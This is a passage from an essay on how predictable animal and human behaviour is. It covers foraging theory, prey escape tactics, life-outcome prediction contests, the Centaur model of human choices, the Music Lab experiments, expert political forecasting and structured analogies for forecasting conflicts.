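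Mistakes may not reduce an animal's intake much. With Okuyama's curve and a travel time of 100, an animal that stays twice as long as it should loses only 10%. But an animal that leaves after half the ideal time also loses 10%, so the small loss can't explain why most of the errors are in the same direction.

Nonacs thinks the theorem leaves out hunger and danger, which both matter to animals. In his simulations, foragers could starve or be killed by predators. Some patches hid a predator, so the longer a forager had fed undisturbed, the safer its patch probably was, while every trip carried a 5% chance of death. Foragers that balanced hunger against danger stayed longer than the theorem predicts. Hunger seems to matter to real animals too, since blue jays overstayed more when researchers had fed them beforehand.

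Other failures come from the choice of currency or from limits on what the animal can do. Pyke considers energy a reasonable currency for a nectar-feeder that faces no threat from predators, but a poor one for an animal whose foods differ in nutrients or contain toxins. *Stomach fullness shapes prey choice decisions in crab plovers (Dromas ardeola)* points out that the diet rule can also fail when animals can catch food faster than they can digest it. Animals also have imperfect knowledge of their surroundings. Getty and Krebs, in *Lagging partial preference for cryptic prey*, found that great tits were late to adjust to changes in the mix of prey. Their choices best suited average conditions over the past several hours, reaching back into the previous day.

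Some biologists have rejected the whole approach, including Pierce and Ollason (1987) in *Eight reasons why optimal foraging theory is a complete waste of time*. One worry is that a researcher can rescue the theory from any failure by deciding afterwards that the animal was maximizing a different currency. A model adjusted this way describes what the animal did, but it hasn't predicted anything until it forecasts new behavior, such as how long animals will stay where predators roam rather than ambush. Pyke's overall judgment that the theory has succeeded more qualitatively than quantitatively seems fair.

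### When it pays to be unpredictable

Predators exploit prey that behave too predictably. When something disturbs the water beside a fish, the fish typically bends into a C shape and darts the other way. The tentacled snake of Southeast Asia lies in wait in a J shape and twitches its body just before it strikes, which often sends the fish toward its jaws. Catania (2010), in *Born Knowing*, ran 100 trials in which young snakes struck at minnows on the other side of a plastic sheet. The twitch startled the fish 88 times, and 74 of those escapes went away from the snake's body. The snakes aimed at where the fish's head was going to be. Catania doesn't expect fish to evolve a defense, because these snakes are rare and the reflex usually helps the fish.

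Many other animals vary their direction of escape, and biologists have long assumed that this stops predators from anticipating them. But according to *Multiple preferred escape trajectories are explained by a geometric model*, prey may use a few preferred directions that each give them a good head start. If so, an observer could rule out many directions but still not know which one the animal will take.

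Szopa-Comley and Ioannou (2022), in *Responsive robotic prey reveal how predators adapt to predictability in escape tactics*, tested whether fleeing in random directions helps prey. They used blue acara cichlids, predatory fish that chase guppies in the wild. A robot under the tank used magnets to move an artificial prey item, making it flee when a fish came within 27 cm. Over 20 trials, some fish met prey that always fled at the same angle to their approach, while others met prey that fled at a random angle each time.

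The fish that met consistent prey learned what to expect. Before the prey moved, they approached faster if it was going to flee straight away from them. The fish that met random prey could not predict its direction. They compensated by approaching at intermediate speeds and accelerating harder during the chase when the prey fled at a sharp angle to their approach. Both groups took about the same time to catch the prey, so random escape gave the prey no clear benefit.

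Erratic escape may still be useful. The robot fled rather slowly and in a straight line, so only its starting angle was random. The extra acceleration may also tire a predator over a long chase. Szopa-Comley and Ioannou think unpredictability may work better against ambush predators, which typically can't correct their course once they strike. In earlier experiments, people hunting virtual prey were less accurate when it turned abruptly.

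Fruit flies provide more favorable but less direct evidence. In *Development under predation risk increases serotonin-signaling, variability of turning behavior and survival* (2023), Krama, Munkevics and colleagues raised some flies with a jumping spider present and others without one. As adults, the flies raised with spiders differed more from one another in how often they turned right in a Y-shaped maze. When the researchers later put flies in jars with spiders for twelve hours, 62% of those raised with spiders survived, compared with 30% of the others. A drug that blocks the production of serotonin, a chemical messenger in the brain, reduced both the variation and the survival of the flies raised with spiders. But the flies raised with spiders also differed from the others in other ways, such as turning less often, so their turning preferences may not be what saved them. The experiment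 also measured variation between flies, not within each fly, so each one may still have been easy to predict from its own earlier turns.

### How much does one animal vary?

An animal may behave differently on two occasions because something in its surroundings has changed, such as the temperature or the presence of a predator. Biologists call this plasticity, and an observer who knows about the change can predict the animal's response. Okuyama uses the term "behavioral unpredictability" only for the variation that remains after researchers have accounted for such influences.

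Winter, Wirsching and Schielzeth (2023) measured this variation in *Condition dependence of (un)predictability in escape behavior of a grasshopper species* by chasing each of 132 grasshoppers ten times with a device that imitated a predator. Differences between the grasshoppers' averages explained about 28% of the variance in how far they jumped, but only 11% of the variance in the angle of the jump and 7% in how close the device got before they fled. Knowing an individual's habits therefore helps much more in predicting how far it will jump, which depends partly on its legs and weight, than in predicting when or in what direction. Winter and colleagues cite an earlier analysis of many species, which found that differences between individuals' averages account for only about 40% of the variation in behavior.

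Winter and colleagues also asked whether this variation was a skill or a series of mistakes. They injected half of the grasshoppers with dead bacteria to weaken them. If varied jumps were mistakes, the weakened animals should have varied more. Instead, their jump lengths varied less, which suggests that being unpredictable takes some effort. The evidence is thin, though. The weakened grasshoppers also jumped less far, and their variation shrank roughly in proportion, so the reduced variation may be a side effect of shorter jumps. The injection had no detectable effect on variation in their timing or direction.

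### Does it help to imagine oneself in the animal's place?

Most people predict an animal's behavior by asking what they would do in its position. This resembles the intentional stance, but the observer may wrongly assume that the animal has human desires and senses.

In 1894, the British psychologist C. Lloyd Morgan proposed a rule, known as Morgan's canon, against explaining an animal's action by a higher mental faculty when a lower one would do. Morgan's fox terrier, Tony, could open a garden gate by lifting the latch with his head. Morgan had seen him push his head between the railings in various places until he happened to lift the latch, and then slowly get better at it. Someone who knew this history would not expect Tony to open an unfamiliar latch at the first attempt, though a visitor who had not seen him learn might have thought that he understood latches.

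The canon's most famous success was the case of Clever Hans, a horse in Berlin that appeared to do arithmetic by tapping out answers with a hoof. Whether Hans was calculating or picking up cues from the questioner, he would be expected to answer correctly as long as the questioner knew the answer. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst therefore tried questioners who didn't, and Hans failed. The horse had been responding to tiny movements that people made without realizing it when the taps reached the right number.

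Catania's snakes are a similar case. They were born in the laboratory and had eaten only dead fish from the hand. When a glass barrier prevented their twitch from startling a fish, they still struck to one side of the fish, where it would have been if it had fled. A person who imagined hunting like one of these snakes might wrongly suppose that it had learned how fish flee.

The primatologist Frans de Waal thought scientists had taken this caution too far. In the 1990s he coined "anthropodenial" for the refusal to see humanlike traits in animals or animal-like traits in people. He argued that if chimpanzees and humans behave alike in similar situations, the simplest assumption is that similar mental processes cause the behavior, because the two species share a recent ancestor. The argument is weaker for an octopus or a crow, whose intelligence evolved independently of ours.

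Good practical evidence supports de Waal. In 1946 the psychologist Donald Hebb described a two-year attempt at the Yerkes primate laboratories to record the temperaments of chimpanzees without using human terms. It produced an almost endless list of separate acts in which nobody could find a pattern. When the staff instead called one animal shy and another hostile to strangers, a newcomer could use the descriptions to handle the chimpanzees safely.

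Each approach has also made the better prediction in an experiment on what chimpanzees understand about seeing. In 1996, Daniel Povinelli and Timothy Eddy let young chimpanzees beg for food from two people, one of whom could not see them because, for example, she had a bucket over her head. A human would beg from the person who could see, but the chimpanzees mostly chose between the two at random. Four years later, Brian Hare and colleagues had a low-ranking chimpanzee compete for food with a dominant one. The low-ranking chimpanzee went more often for food that a barrier hid from its rival, as a person would. Researchers still disagree about whether such chimpanzees understand what others see or follow simpler rules about rivals and barriers. Unlike begging from someone with a bucket on her head, though, competing with a dominant group member is a problem that chimpanzees regularly face.

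## Are individual people harder to predict than societies?

Unlike great tits and grasshoppers, people can answer questions about their past, circumstances and plans. Social scientists have collected such answers for decades, and several teams have tested how much of a person's later life those answers predict.

### How much of a child's future can a survey predict?

The Fragile Families study follows several thousand children born in large American cities around 2000, many of them to unmarried parents. Researchers interviewed the parents at the birth and returned when the child was 1, 3, 5, 9 and 15 years old. Before releasing the age-15 data, Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues held a prediction contest, which they describe in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (2020). They gave 160 teams 12,942 variables about 4,242 families, along with six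 age-15 outcomes for half of the families, and asked them to predict those outcomes for the other half. The outcomes were the child's grades, the child's perseverance or "grit", the household's material hardship, whether the household had been evicted, whether the main caregiver had lost a job, and whether the caregiver had joined a training program.

The best predictions had an R² of 0.23 for material hardship and 0.19 for grades. For the other four outcomes, the best R² was between 0.03 and 0.06. An R² of 0.19 means the typical error (the square root of the mean squared error) is only 10% smaller than it would be from guessing the average for every child.

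A much simpler model did nearly as well using the mother's race, education and marital status at the birth, plus one measure of the outcome (or something close to it) from age 9. Many teams that used thousands of variables and elaborate machine learning did worse. The teams' predictions were closer to one another than to the actual outcomes, and all the teams tended to predict badly for the same families, such as those of children with unusually high or low grades.

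Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) predicted 484 outcomes from the same study to check whether the organizers had picked six unusually difficult ones. They used up to 15,160 models for each outcome. *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds* reports a median R² of 0.03 and a median gain of 0.01 over a regression on a single variable. For 31% of the outcomes, the selected model did no better than guessing the average.

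Some outcomes were much more predictable. The R² was 0.63 for whether the caregiver was married to the child's other biological parent, 0.62 for the child's height and 0.53 for household income. These things tend to persist, so earlier measurements predict later ones well. For height, a model that used only the child's sex and height percentile at age 9 did as well as the best complex model.

### Missing information or chance?

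Garip, in *What failure to predict life outcomes can teach us*, gives two possible explanations for the teams' failure. The surveys may have missed important parts of people's lives, or life may be too idiosyncratic for anyone to predict well. Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2023), in *The origins of unpredictability in life trajectory prediction tasks*, use a standard formula to separate the sources of error:

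expected squared error = irreducible error + learning error

Irreducible error, which sets the noise ceiling, is the variation in outcomes among people who look identical in the data. Learning error is the gap between a model's prediction for those people and their true average outcome. Adding more families to the study would reduce only the learning error. Asking each family more questions could reduce the irreducible error, but would make the averages harder to learn. The study covers only a few thousand families, and even if all 12,942 variables were yes-or-no questions, there would be more possible combinations of answers than atoms in the universe.

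To find out what the data had missed, Lundberg and colleagues interviewed 40 of the families, including many whose children's grades were far from the prediction. The best model had predicted a grade average of 3.15 out of 4 for a boy they call Charles, who reported 1.75. He attended school online, and that term he had moved from the dining room to the basement, where he played video games. A survey at age 9 could not have recorded this change. His grades recovered once his mother found out.

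Better questions might have helped in other cases. A girl the researchers call Hennessey had described her relationship with her mother as "not very close", the lowest of four options. She later told the interviewers that the two fought physically and that her mother sometimes called the police. Her grade average was 1.25, while the prediction was 2.71. These explanations are plausible, but they were made in hindsight, and other children may have lived through similar things and kept their grades up. The interviewers didn't find a short list of extra questions that would have made the predictions much better.

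A Dutch contest gives a better idea of how much chance matters. Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues (2026), in *Births are difficult to predict even with rich survey and full-population register data*, report how 147 researchers tried to predict which residents aged 18 to 45 would have a child between 2021 and 2023. Some used a survey with known outcomes for 987 people in the training data. Others used government records on about four million. The score, called F1, combines precision (the share of predicted parents who had a child) with recall (the share of actual parents whom the model identified):

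F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

The best survey model had a precision of 91% and a recall of 66%, for an F1 of 0.76. The best model based on government records had an F1 of 0.59. The gap was partly because births were more common in the survey sample, but the survey model still did at least as well after the researchers adjusted for that. A model that used only people's survey answers about whether and when they intended to have children scored 0.64. Training on more than about 100,000 people improved the government-records predictions little further.

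Sivak and colleagues then simulated a population in which age, partnership and intentions fully determined who tried to have a child. They left only the timing of conception, pregnancy loss and contraceptive failure to chance. A model given everything except these chance events scored between 0.86 and 0.94 on the survey task, depending on how many births result from failed contraception. By this estimate, biological chance accounts for roughly a quarter to somewhat over half of the gap between the best survey model's score and a perfect one. The true share may be larger, because the simulated people never changed their minds or separated.

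Yan and Rahal (2024), in *On the Unknowable Limits to Prediction*, accept that some error is pure chance but argue that researchers can't tell how much. Error that looks like chance may become predictable with better measurements, and nobody can know in advance what researchers will learn to measure. This is a good reason not to treat an R² of 0.19 as a fixed limit. But it makes little difference to someone forecasting a child's grades six years ahead, because no available measurement would reveal a future event like Charles's move to the basement.

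### Predicting the next choice in an experiment

Laboratory experiments remove most of these difficulties. Participants choose from a short list of options, the experimenter records what they see, and the forecast covers only the next few seconds.

In *Centaur*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024) further trained Meta's language model Llama on more than 10 million choices by some 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments, each translated into text. In many of the experiments, people choose repeatedly between slot machines with unknown payouts, while others test memory or the ability to sort objects into categories. The resulting model, also called Centaur, predicts each choice from the instructions and everything the participant has seen and done so far.

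Binz and colleagues tested Centaur on people whose data they had held back from its training. They scored each model by the average negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the choice a person actually made, so lower is better. Centaur scored 0.44, compared with 0.56 for models that psychologists had designed for particular experiments and 0.58 for Llama without the extra training. These scores correspond to typical probabilities of 64%, 57% and 56%. Centaur predicted choices better than the specialized models in almost every experiment, but it still often failed to predict them.

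It also predicted choices well in moderately changed experiments, one that replaced spaceships with magic carpets and one that used three slot machines instead of two. It did less well in logical reasoning, which was deliberately left out of its training data. On that task, the extra training raised the typical probability it gave to a person's actual answer only from about 15% to 19%.

In another test, Centaur took the place of participants who had to predict an opponent's choices in simple economic games. It was right 64% of the time about human opponents but only 35% of the time about artificial ones whose choices had matching statistics. Binz and colleagues count this as a success because the human participants had shown the same pattern. People's skill at predicting one another may therefore not carry over to unfamiliar minds.

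Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, point out that a model can predict each of a person's choices well but still not behave like a person when it acts on its own. Suppose the better of two slot machines becomes the worse one halfway through an experiment. People usually repeat their last choice, so a model that always predicts repetition will be right on most trials. But if it plays by itself, it will never switch. When they let Centaur play this kind of game, it stayed with the first machine to the end in some runs. On a card-sorting test that wasn't in Centaur's training data, a specialized model was better than Centaur both at predicting people's choices and at producing humanlike ones.

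Binz and colleagues reported that Centaur explored the machines in one slot-machine task much as people do, but Namazova and colleagues found that its choices in the same task differed substantially from people's.

Other critics question what Centaur's accuracy reveals about the mind. Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026), in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, came close to its results on one well-known task using language models that were given a description of the task but not trained on it. Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, argue that Centaur doesn't explain how people think and could probably learn to fit behavior that no human would show. As with Dennett's chess computer, predicting behavior successfully doesn't reveal the mechanism that produces it.

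Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, suggest a more modest use for such models: estimating the noise ceiling. They trained fourteen smaller models on the same data. The eight they compared most closely scored between 0.51 and 0.54 on new participants, about the same as their own reproduction of Centaur, although the largest of the eight had 23 times as many parameters as the smallest. If added capacity barely helps, most of the remaining variation may be noise that no model could predict from this information. The models also used more than the pattern of past choices, since hiding what participants had seen and been told removed about three quarters of what the models had learned.

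On eighteen new experiments, the same eight models ranged from 0.79 to 1.03, and larger models did better, with no sign of a ceiling. A small model can therefore estimate the noise ceiling only for the kinds of experiment it has trained on. Even for those, Oh and Gobet acknowledge that the plateau may come from the training method. The data also don't track individuals across experiments, so they can't show how much a person's behavior in one situation helps predict their behavior in another.

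### When do individual surprises cancel out?

Totals are easier to predict than single acts when people's surprises are independent, as they were for the animal that made 1,000 turns at a fork. In a society, people often respond to the same events or to one another. If each of n people chooses an option with probability p, and any two people's choices have a correlation of ρ, the variance of the share who choose it is

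variance = p(1 − p) × [1/n + ρ(1 − 1/n)]

The first term in the brackets shrinks as the group grows, but the second approaches ρ. Suppose 10,000 people each have a 50% chance of choosing an option. If they choose independently, the share who choose it has a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points. With a correlation of only 0.01, too weak to notice between any two people, the standard deviation rises to 5 points, and adding more people barely reduces it.

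Dutch births show the same effect. Statistics Netherlands recorded about 169,000 births in 2020, 179,000 in 2021 and 168,000 in 2022. If every couple's chances had stayed the same and births had been independent, the annual total would typically have varied by a few hundred. It changed by more than 10,000 twice in a row because something altered many couples' chances at once. Even so, a forecast that repeated the previous year's total would have been wrong by only 6% or 7%. Nobody could have predicted which couples would have children nearly as accurately.

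Copying can make totals much harder to predict. Suppose two equally good songs start with one download each, and each new listener picks a song with probability equal to its share of downloads so far. If the first listener picks song A, it has two of the three downloads, so the next listener is more likely to pick it too. In the long run, A's share is equally likely to end up anywhere between 0 and 100%. If 1,000 listeners chose independently, A's share would almost certainly be between 45% and 55%.

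Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006), in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, created a real market of this kind, now known as the Music Lab. On a website, 14,341 people listened to songs by unknown bands and could download the ones they liked. Some couldn't see other people's choices, while others saw how often earlier participants had downloaded each song. According to *Of Songs and Men*, there were 48 songs, and the researchers randomly divided the people who saw these counts among eight separate "worlds". Every world started with the same songs and no downloads, so the differences between them showed how much success depended on chance.

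When people could see the download counts, popular songs became more popular, and which songs became popular varied more from one world to another. Both effects were stronger when the website listed the songs in order of downloads. The researchers measured a song's quality by how often people downloaded it without seeing the counts. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but songs in between could finish almost anywhere. "Lockdown" by the band 52metro, which ranked 26th for quality, came first in one world and 40th in another. A forecaster who knew exactly how much people liked each song could not have predicted these results.

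Social influence may not be the only cause of this unpredictability, because putting popular songs at the top of the list also makes people more likely to notice them. *Social influence leads to the formation of diverse local trends* (2021) cites one later experiment in which an item's position had twice as much effect as information about other people's choices. *On the Optimality and Predictability of Cultural Markets with Social Influence* (2015) shows mathematically that if a site ranks songs by quality, copying helps the best songs and the market becomes predictable. How unpredictable a society is therefore depends partly on how information reaches people.

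A market can also become more predictable once it has started. *Predictability and Prediction for an Experimental Cultural Market* (2009) reports methods that identified the Music Lab's winners from very early downloads. The two-song example shows why. If 70 of the first 100 listeners pick song A, its final share will probably be within about five points of 70%.

### How well have experts predicted politics and social change?

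In the best-known test of expert political judgment, which began in the 1980s, the psychologist Philip Tetlock collected tens of thousands of forecasts from 284 professional commentators and advisers on politics and economics. They typically gave the probabilities that a figure such as a country's economic growth or a party's number of seats would rise, fall or stay about the same.

Tetlock published the results in 2005. On average, the experts' forecasts were little more accurate than giving every possibility the same probability. Specialists were no more accurate in their own field than well-informed outsiders. The best human forecasters explained at most about 20% of the variation in outcomes. Simple rules that extended recent trends explained 25% to 30%, and more sophisticated statistical models explained 47%. Past data could therefore predict much of what happened, but the experts often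 missed it. Experts who drew on many different ideas did better than those who explained everything with one big theory.

Tetlock later helped run a team in a forecasting tournament funded by the United States intelligence community. The team found that some volunteers, whom he called superforecasters, were more accurate than others year after year. Most of the questions concerned events less than a year away.

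Social scientists have a similar record in their own subjects. In Forecasting Collaborative (2023), *Insights into the accuracy of social scientists' forecasts of societal change*, 86 teams received past data on topics such as life satisfaction, political polarization and racial bias, and made monthly forecasts for the following year. In a second tournament, 120 teams made forecasts using newer data. On average, the scientists were no more accurate than the combined forecasts of 802 members of the public, or than simple statistical models such as the historical average or a "random walk", which predicts no change from the latest value. Teams did better if they used simpler models, relied on past data and had expertise in the subject.

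The first tournament started in spring 2020, so the scientists had to forecast during a pandemic with no close precedent in their data. But the simple models had no information about the pandemic either. The scientists did only about as well as a random walk, which shows that their theories added little to the latest figures. It doesn't show that society is unpredictable, since a random walk forecast can be very accurate for something that changes slowly.

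### Could anyone predict history in principle?

Some philosophers argue that better data and methods could never make history predictable. In 1957 Karl Popper argued that the growth of knowledge strongly influences human history, and that nobody can scientifically predict what people will discover, because anyone who knew a future discovery today would already have made it. He concluded that no scientific theory can predict the future course of history.

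Popper's argument resembles Yampolskiy's proof that nobody can predict all of a superintelligence's decisions, and it has similar gaps. It rules out predicting the content of a discovery, but not its effects or the rate at which discoveries arrive. From the 1970s, for example, engineers correctly expected the number of transistors on a chip to keep doubling about every two years, long before anyone knew how to make the later chips. Some social quantities also depend little on new knowledge. A demographer in 1950 couldn't have allowed for the contraceptive pill, which went on sale in 1960, but could still have estimated how many 30-year-olds there would be in 1980. Popper accepted such limited forecasts but rejected the belief that history follows laws that let us predict where it is going.

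The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre built on this argument in *After Virtue* (1981), where he lists four sources of unpredictability in human affairs. The first is invention. He imagines someone in the Stone Age predicting that somebody will soon invent the wheel. To explain the prediction, the speaker has to describe a wheel, and by doing so invents it.

MacIntyre's second source of unpredictability is decisions that people haven't made yet. While I am still deliberating between two options, I can't predict which I will choose. An observer might be able to, but the observer also has decisions to make, and some of these may affect me. This limits forecasters who take part in events more than those who only watch. People also often know more about their future choices than MacIntyre's argument suggests. In the Dutch contest, respondents' stated intentions were the most useful information in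 the survey.

The third source is that people try to outguess one another, as in matching pennies, and often hide what they want or which game they are playing. This applies more to generals and negotiators than to people choosing breakfast.

The last source is pure accident. MacIntyre uses the old example of Cleopatra's nose, whose length supposedly changed Roman history by attracting Mark Antony. Some accidents don't matter for a whole society, as Charles's video games had no effect on average grades in the United States. But an accident can change a society's course if it happens to someone with great power, or if people copy its effects, as they copied the first few downloads in the Music Lab.

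MacIntyre also lists reasons why much of social life is predictable. People keep to schedules to coordinate, many rates stay stable even when nobody knows their causes, and both nature and social structure limit what people can do. He doesn't claim that human behavior is random or impossible to explain afterwards. He explains why exact, long-range forecasts of history will fail, but not how far ahead a particular forecast can reach, which only a record of past forecasts can show.

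### Forecasts that change what they predict

People, unlike planets, may respond to forecasts about themselves. In 1948, the sociologist Robert Merton described how a false rumor that a bank is about to fail can make customers withdraw their money, causing the bank to fail. Other forecasts can prevent what they predict, as when drivers avoid a road because the radio has predicted a traffic jam.

Matthew Salganik and Duncan Watts tested this in another version of the Music Lab, with 12,207 participants, which they describe in *Leading the Herd Astray*. They reversed the songs' popularity ranking, so that the least popular song appeared to be the most popular. Most songs then moved toward their false rank, but the very best songs eventually recovered, so the false ranking did not come true for the market as a whole.

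A public forecast can still be correct if the forecaster allows for people's reactions to it. Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani proved this in 1954 for cases in which the reaction changes smoothly with the forecast. Suppose 60% of drivers will use a bridge if the radio predicts that nobody will, and that this share falls by half a percentage point for every point in the forecast. If the radio announces 60%, only 30% of drivers will use the bridge. But it can announce 40% and be right, because that forecast lowers the share by 20 points, from 60% to 40%.

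This works because drivers differ, and a slightly higher forecast puts off only a few more of them. A single person's response can switch completely. If I hear your prediction of whether I will turn left or right and am determined to prove you wrong, no prediction you tell me can be correct, though one you keep hidden still could be. In this respect, a single person can be harder to predict than a crowd, even for a forecaster who understands both perfectly. A crowd can behave the same way if everyone has the same threshold, for example if all the drivers avoid the bridge when the forecast is above 50% and use it otherwise.

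### Which social quantities are predictable, and for how long?

The most predictable social quantities change slowly because they depend on people or things that already exist. Everyone who will be 40 in twenty years is already 20, so a demographer needs to estimate only deaths and migration. In 1958 the United Nations projected a world population of about 6.3 billion in 2000, and the actual figure was about 6.1 billion. Errors for single countries are usually larger, since wars and migration affect one country more than the world as a whole.

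Rates that depend on current decisions, such as birth rates, are often close to the previous year's, though they can change quickly when many people's circumstances change together. Forecasts that assume the latest rate will continue are hard to improve on for the next year. Their errors grow over longer periods as more events affect the rate.

Elections combine millions of choices, but the same news can move many voters in the same direction. By the final week, most people have decided how to vote, and pollsters can ask them. Will Jennings and Christopher Wlezien compared national polls from 45 countries with the election results and found that final-week polls missed a party's or candidate's share of the vote by about two percentage points on average. Polls that accurate can identify the winner of a one-sided election but not of a close one.

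Turning points are much harder to forecast than trends. According to the economist Prakash Loungani, forecasters predicted only two of the 60 national recessions of the 1990s a year in advance. Tetlock found that his experts' accuracy on political and economic questions fell toward chance when they forecast about five years ahead. Outcomes that depend on people copying one another, such as which of several good songs will become a hit, are the hardest to forecast because useful evidence appears only after the copying has begun.

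## How much do historical analogies improve forecasts about people?

Demographers can forecast a population from birth and death rates, but no such rates exist for many of the decisions people most want to predict, such as whether a government will back down in a crisis. For these decisions, forecasters usually look for a past case that seems similar. Green and Armstrong (2004), in *Structured Analogies for Forecasting*, cite research that found a third of the testimony at a Senate hearing on the first American development aid program relied on analogies.

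### Korea, Munich and Dien Bien Phu

In 1965, President Lyndon Johnson and his advisers had to decide whether to bomb North Vietnam and send combat troops to the South. Khong (1992), in *Analogies at War*, studied their reasoning using interviews with senior officials and declassified documents, and concluded that three analogies mattered most. Many officials compared Vietnam with Korea, where an American-led force had pushed back a communist invasion from the north after 1950. This analogy implied that the United States faced outside aggression that its troops could stop. Officials also recalled the Munich agreement of 1938, in which Britain and France let Hitler take part of Czechoslovakia, and were at war with him a year later. That implied that giving way in Vietnam would lead to a bigger war. The third analogy was Dien Bien Phu, the base where Vietnamese communist forces defeated the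 French in 1954, which implied that the Americans would lose too.

Khong argues that historical analogies shaped American decisions about Vietnam, though politicians may also decide first and look for a flattering analogy afterwards. The analogy with Korea helps explain how the United States fought in Vietnam as well as why. China had entered the Korean War when American troops approached its border, and officials who feared a repeat preferred gradual bombing to the heavier attacks that some generals wanted. Someone who needed the analogy only to justify the war would have had no use for the example of China's intervention.

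George Ball, a senior State Department official, thought Korea was the wrong comparison. South Korea had a stable government and an army willing to fight, and the United Nations had backed its defense against an open invasion. South Vietnam had none of these advantages, and much of the fighting there was an insurgency. Ball took the French defeat in Vietnam more seriously. His opponents replied that France had been a colonial power with little support at home. In hindsight, Ball's view looks better, but in 1965 the three cases supported conflicting forecasts, and officials had no agreed way to choose among them.

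Green and Armstrong suspect that people often stop searching once they find an analogy that supports what they already expect. Their example is a proposed oil refinery at Eastport, Maine. American regulators approved it partly because of the record of Milford Haven, a British oil port. They considered Milford Haven the most comparable site and did not look for others. Two researchers pointed out in 1986 that the port had not operated long enough to show that it was safe. In 1996, a supertanker ran aground nearby and spilled 70,000 tonnes of crude oil.

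The political scientist Richard Neustadt and the historian Ernest May proposed a remedy in *Thinking in Time* (1986). They advised officials to write down what they know about the present situation, what is unclear and what they are presuming, and then to list its likenesses to and differences from the past case. For Korea and Vietnam, the likenesses would include a divided country and a communist north with Chinese and Soviet support, and many of the differences would be the ones Ball raised. Such a list makes it harder to overlook an awkward difference. But it doesn't show which differences matter, because that depends on what caused the earlier outcome, and it doesn't produce a forecast that anyone can score.

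### Turning analogies into a forecast

Green and Armstrong designed a procedure, called structured analogies, for turning experts' analogies into a forecast. An administrator writes a short, neutral description of the target situation with a list of possible outcomes, and recruits experts, ideally at least five, who are likely to know of similar situations. Each expert describes as many analogies as possible before considering how similar they are to the target. The expert then notes the similarities and differences, rates each analogy from 0 to 10, and picks the listed outcome that best matches how each case ended. Finally, the administrator derives the forecast using a fixed rule, such as adopting the outcome of the highest-rated analogy.

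Suppose a city's bus drivers threaten to strike over new schedules. The administrator lists four outcomes: the city withdraws the schedules (A), the two sides compromise without a strike (B), they compromise after a strike of less than a week (C), or the strike lasts longer (D). One expert offers three analogies:

| Past case | How the expert knows it | Main difference | Similarity | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
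| Ferry crews' dispute over shifts | Mediated it | Smaller union | 8 | C |
| Rail dispute over staffing | News reports | National government involved | 5 | B |
| Teachers' dispute over hours | Sister took part | Stronger public support | 4 | B |

The ferry dispute has the highest rating, so this expert's forecast is C, a short strike. The forecast would be B if the administrator instead counted cases, since two of the three ended in B, or added up the ratings, which total 9 for B and 8 for C. If the closest analogies of three out of five experts ended in C, the administrator might announce C as the most likely outcome, with a probability of about 60%, though five experts give only a rough estimate.

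Green and Armstrong reproduce one completed questionnaire, about a telephone company's hostile bid for a smaller rival. The expert, who reported more than 20 years' experience with conflicts, rated a bank takeover 8, which pointed to a successful bid at the offered price. The bidder actually bought only the rival's mobile phone business. The expert's third analogy, rated just 3, had pointed to that outcome.

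### How well did the methods do on eight real conflicts?

Green and Armstrong tested the procedure on eight real conflicts, including that takeover, a nurses' pay dispute, and a 1975 confrontation between Iraq and Syria over the water of the Euphrates. They disguised past conflicts that participants seemed likely to recognize, and threw out answers from experts who identified the conflict. Participants read at most two pages about each conflict and chose from three to six possible outcomes. Random choice would have been right 28% of the time on average.

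In companion studies, Green compared other forecasting methods. For *Forecasting decisions in conflict situations* (2002), he emailed 558 game theorists, 21 of whom supplied forecasts. He also had students act out the conflicts, a method he calls simulated interaction. Each student read a description of one role, then read about the situation and met the other players to negotiate, often for up to an hour. In the nurses' dispute, a group that hadn't agreed after half an hour had to accept another student as mediator. Each group's decision counted as a forecast.

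*Game theory, simulated interaction, and unaided judgement for forecasting decisions in conflicts* (Green, 2005) extended the comparison to all eight conflicts. Before giving talks on the subject, Green and Armstrong asked 77 people with an interest in conflicts how accurate they expected each method to be. Their median guesses were 50% for game theorists, 40% for student role-players and 30% for students using their own judgment. The table shows the percentage of correct forecasts.

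| Conflict | Chance | Students, unaided | Experts, unaided | Game theorists | Structured analogies | Role-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telephone company takeover | 25 | 29 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 40 |
| Artists occupying a gallery | 17 | 5 | 10 | 6 | 27 | 29 |
| Football players' pay | 25 | 13 | 18 | 29 | 57 | 60 |
| Employee's pay grade | 25 | 35 | 31 | 43 | 36 | 60 |
| Investment in new plants | 33 | 35 | 36 | 22 | 38 | 59 |
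| Selling appliances in supermarkets | 33 | 15 | 38 | 23 | 50 | 75 |
| Iraq and Syria over water | 33 | 51 | 50 | 75 | 92 | 90 |
| Nurses' pay | 33 | 64 | 73 | 50 | 57 | 82 |
| Average | 28 | 31 | 32 | 31 | 46 | 62 |

Unaided experts did barely better than chance. Forecasts from structured analogies were more accurate in seven of the eight conflicts, reducing the average error by 21%. Accuracy was 56% for experts who could think of at least two analogies, compared with 38% for those who offered only one. It reached 60% when experts with at least two analogies also had direct experience of the closest analogy, or knew it through someone close to them. The 60% figure comes from only 23 forecasts, or about three per conflict, so changing one forecast in a typical conflict would move the average by about four percentage points.

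Experts who had spent at least five years managing conflicts were slightly less accurate than the others, and discussing the cases with colleagues made little difference. After listing their analogies, the experts made their own predictions, which were right 42% of the time, compared with 46% for the fixed rule. In the 22 cases where an expert's prediction contradicted that expert's own analogies, the predictions were 25% accurate, while the rule would have been 45% accurate.

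It is less clear how much the listing itself contributed. Green and Armstrong did not randomly assign a fixed group of experts to the methods, and they counted experts who couldn't think of any analogies as unaided. The structured forecasts therefore all came from people who knew of a similar case and might have done better even without listing it. In 2015, Konstantinos Nikolopoulos and colleagues tested the procedure on other unusual events and found a smaller average improvement over unaided judgment, about 8%. In their tests, letting experts discuss the problem in groups helped much more.

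### Was the comparison fair to game theory?

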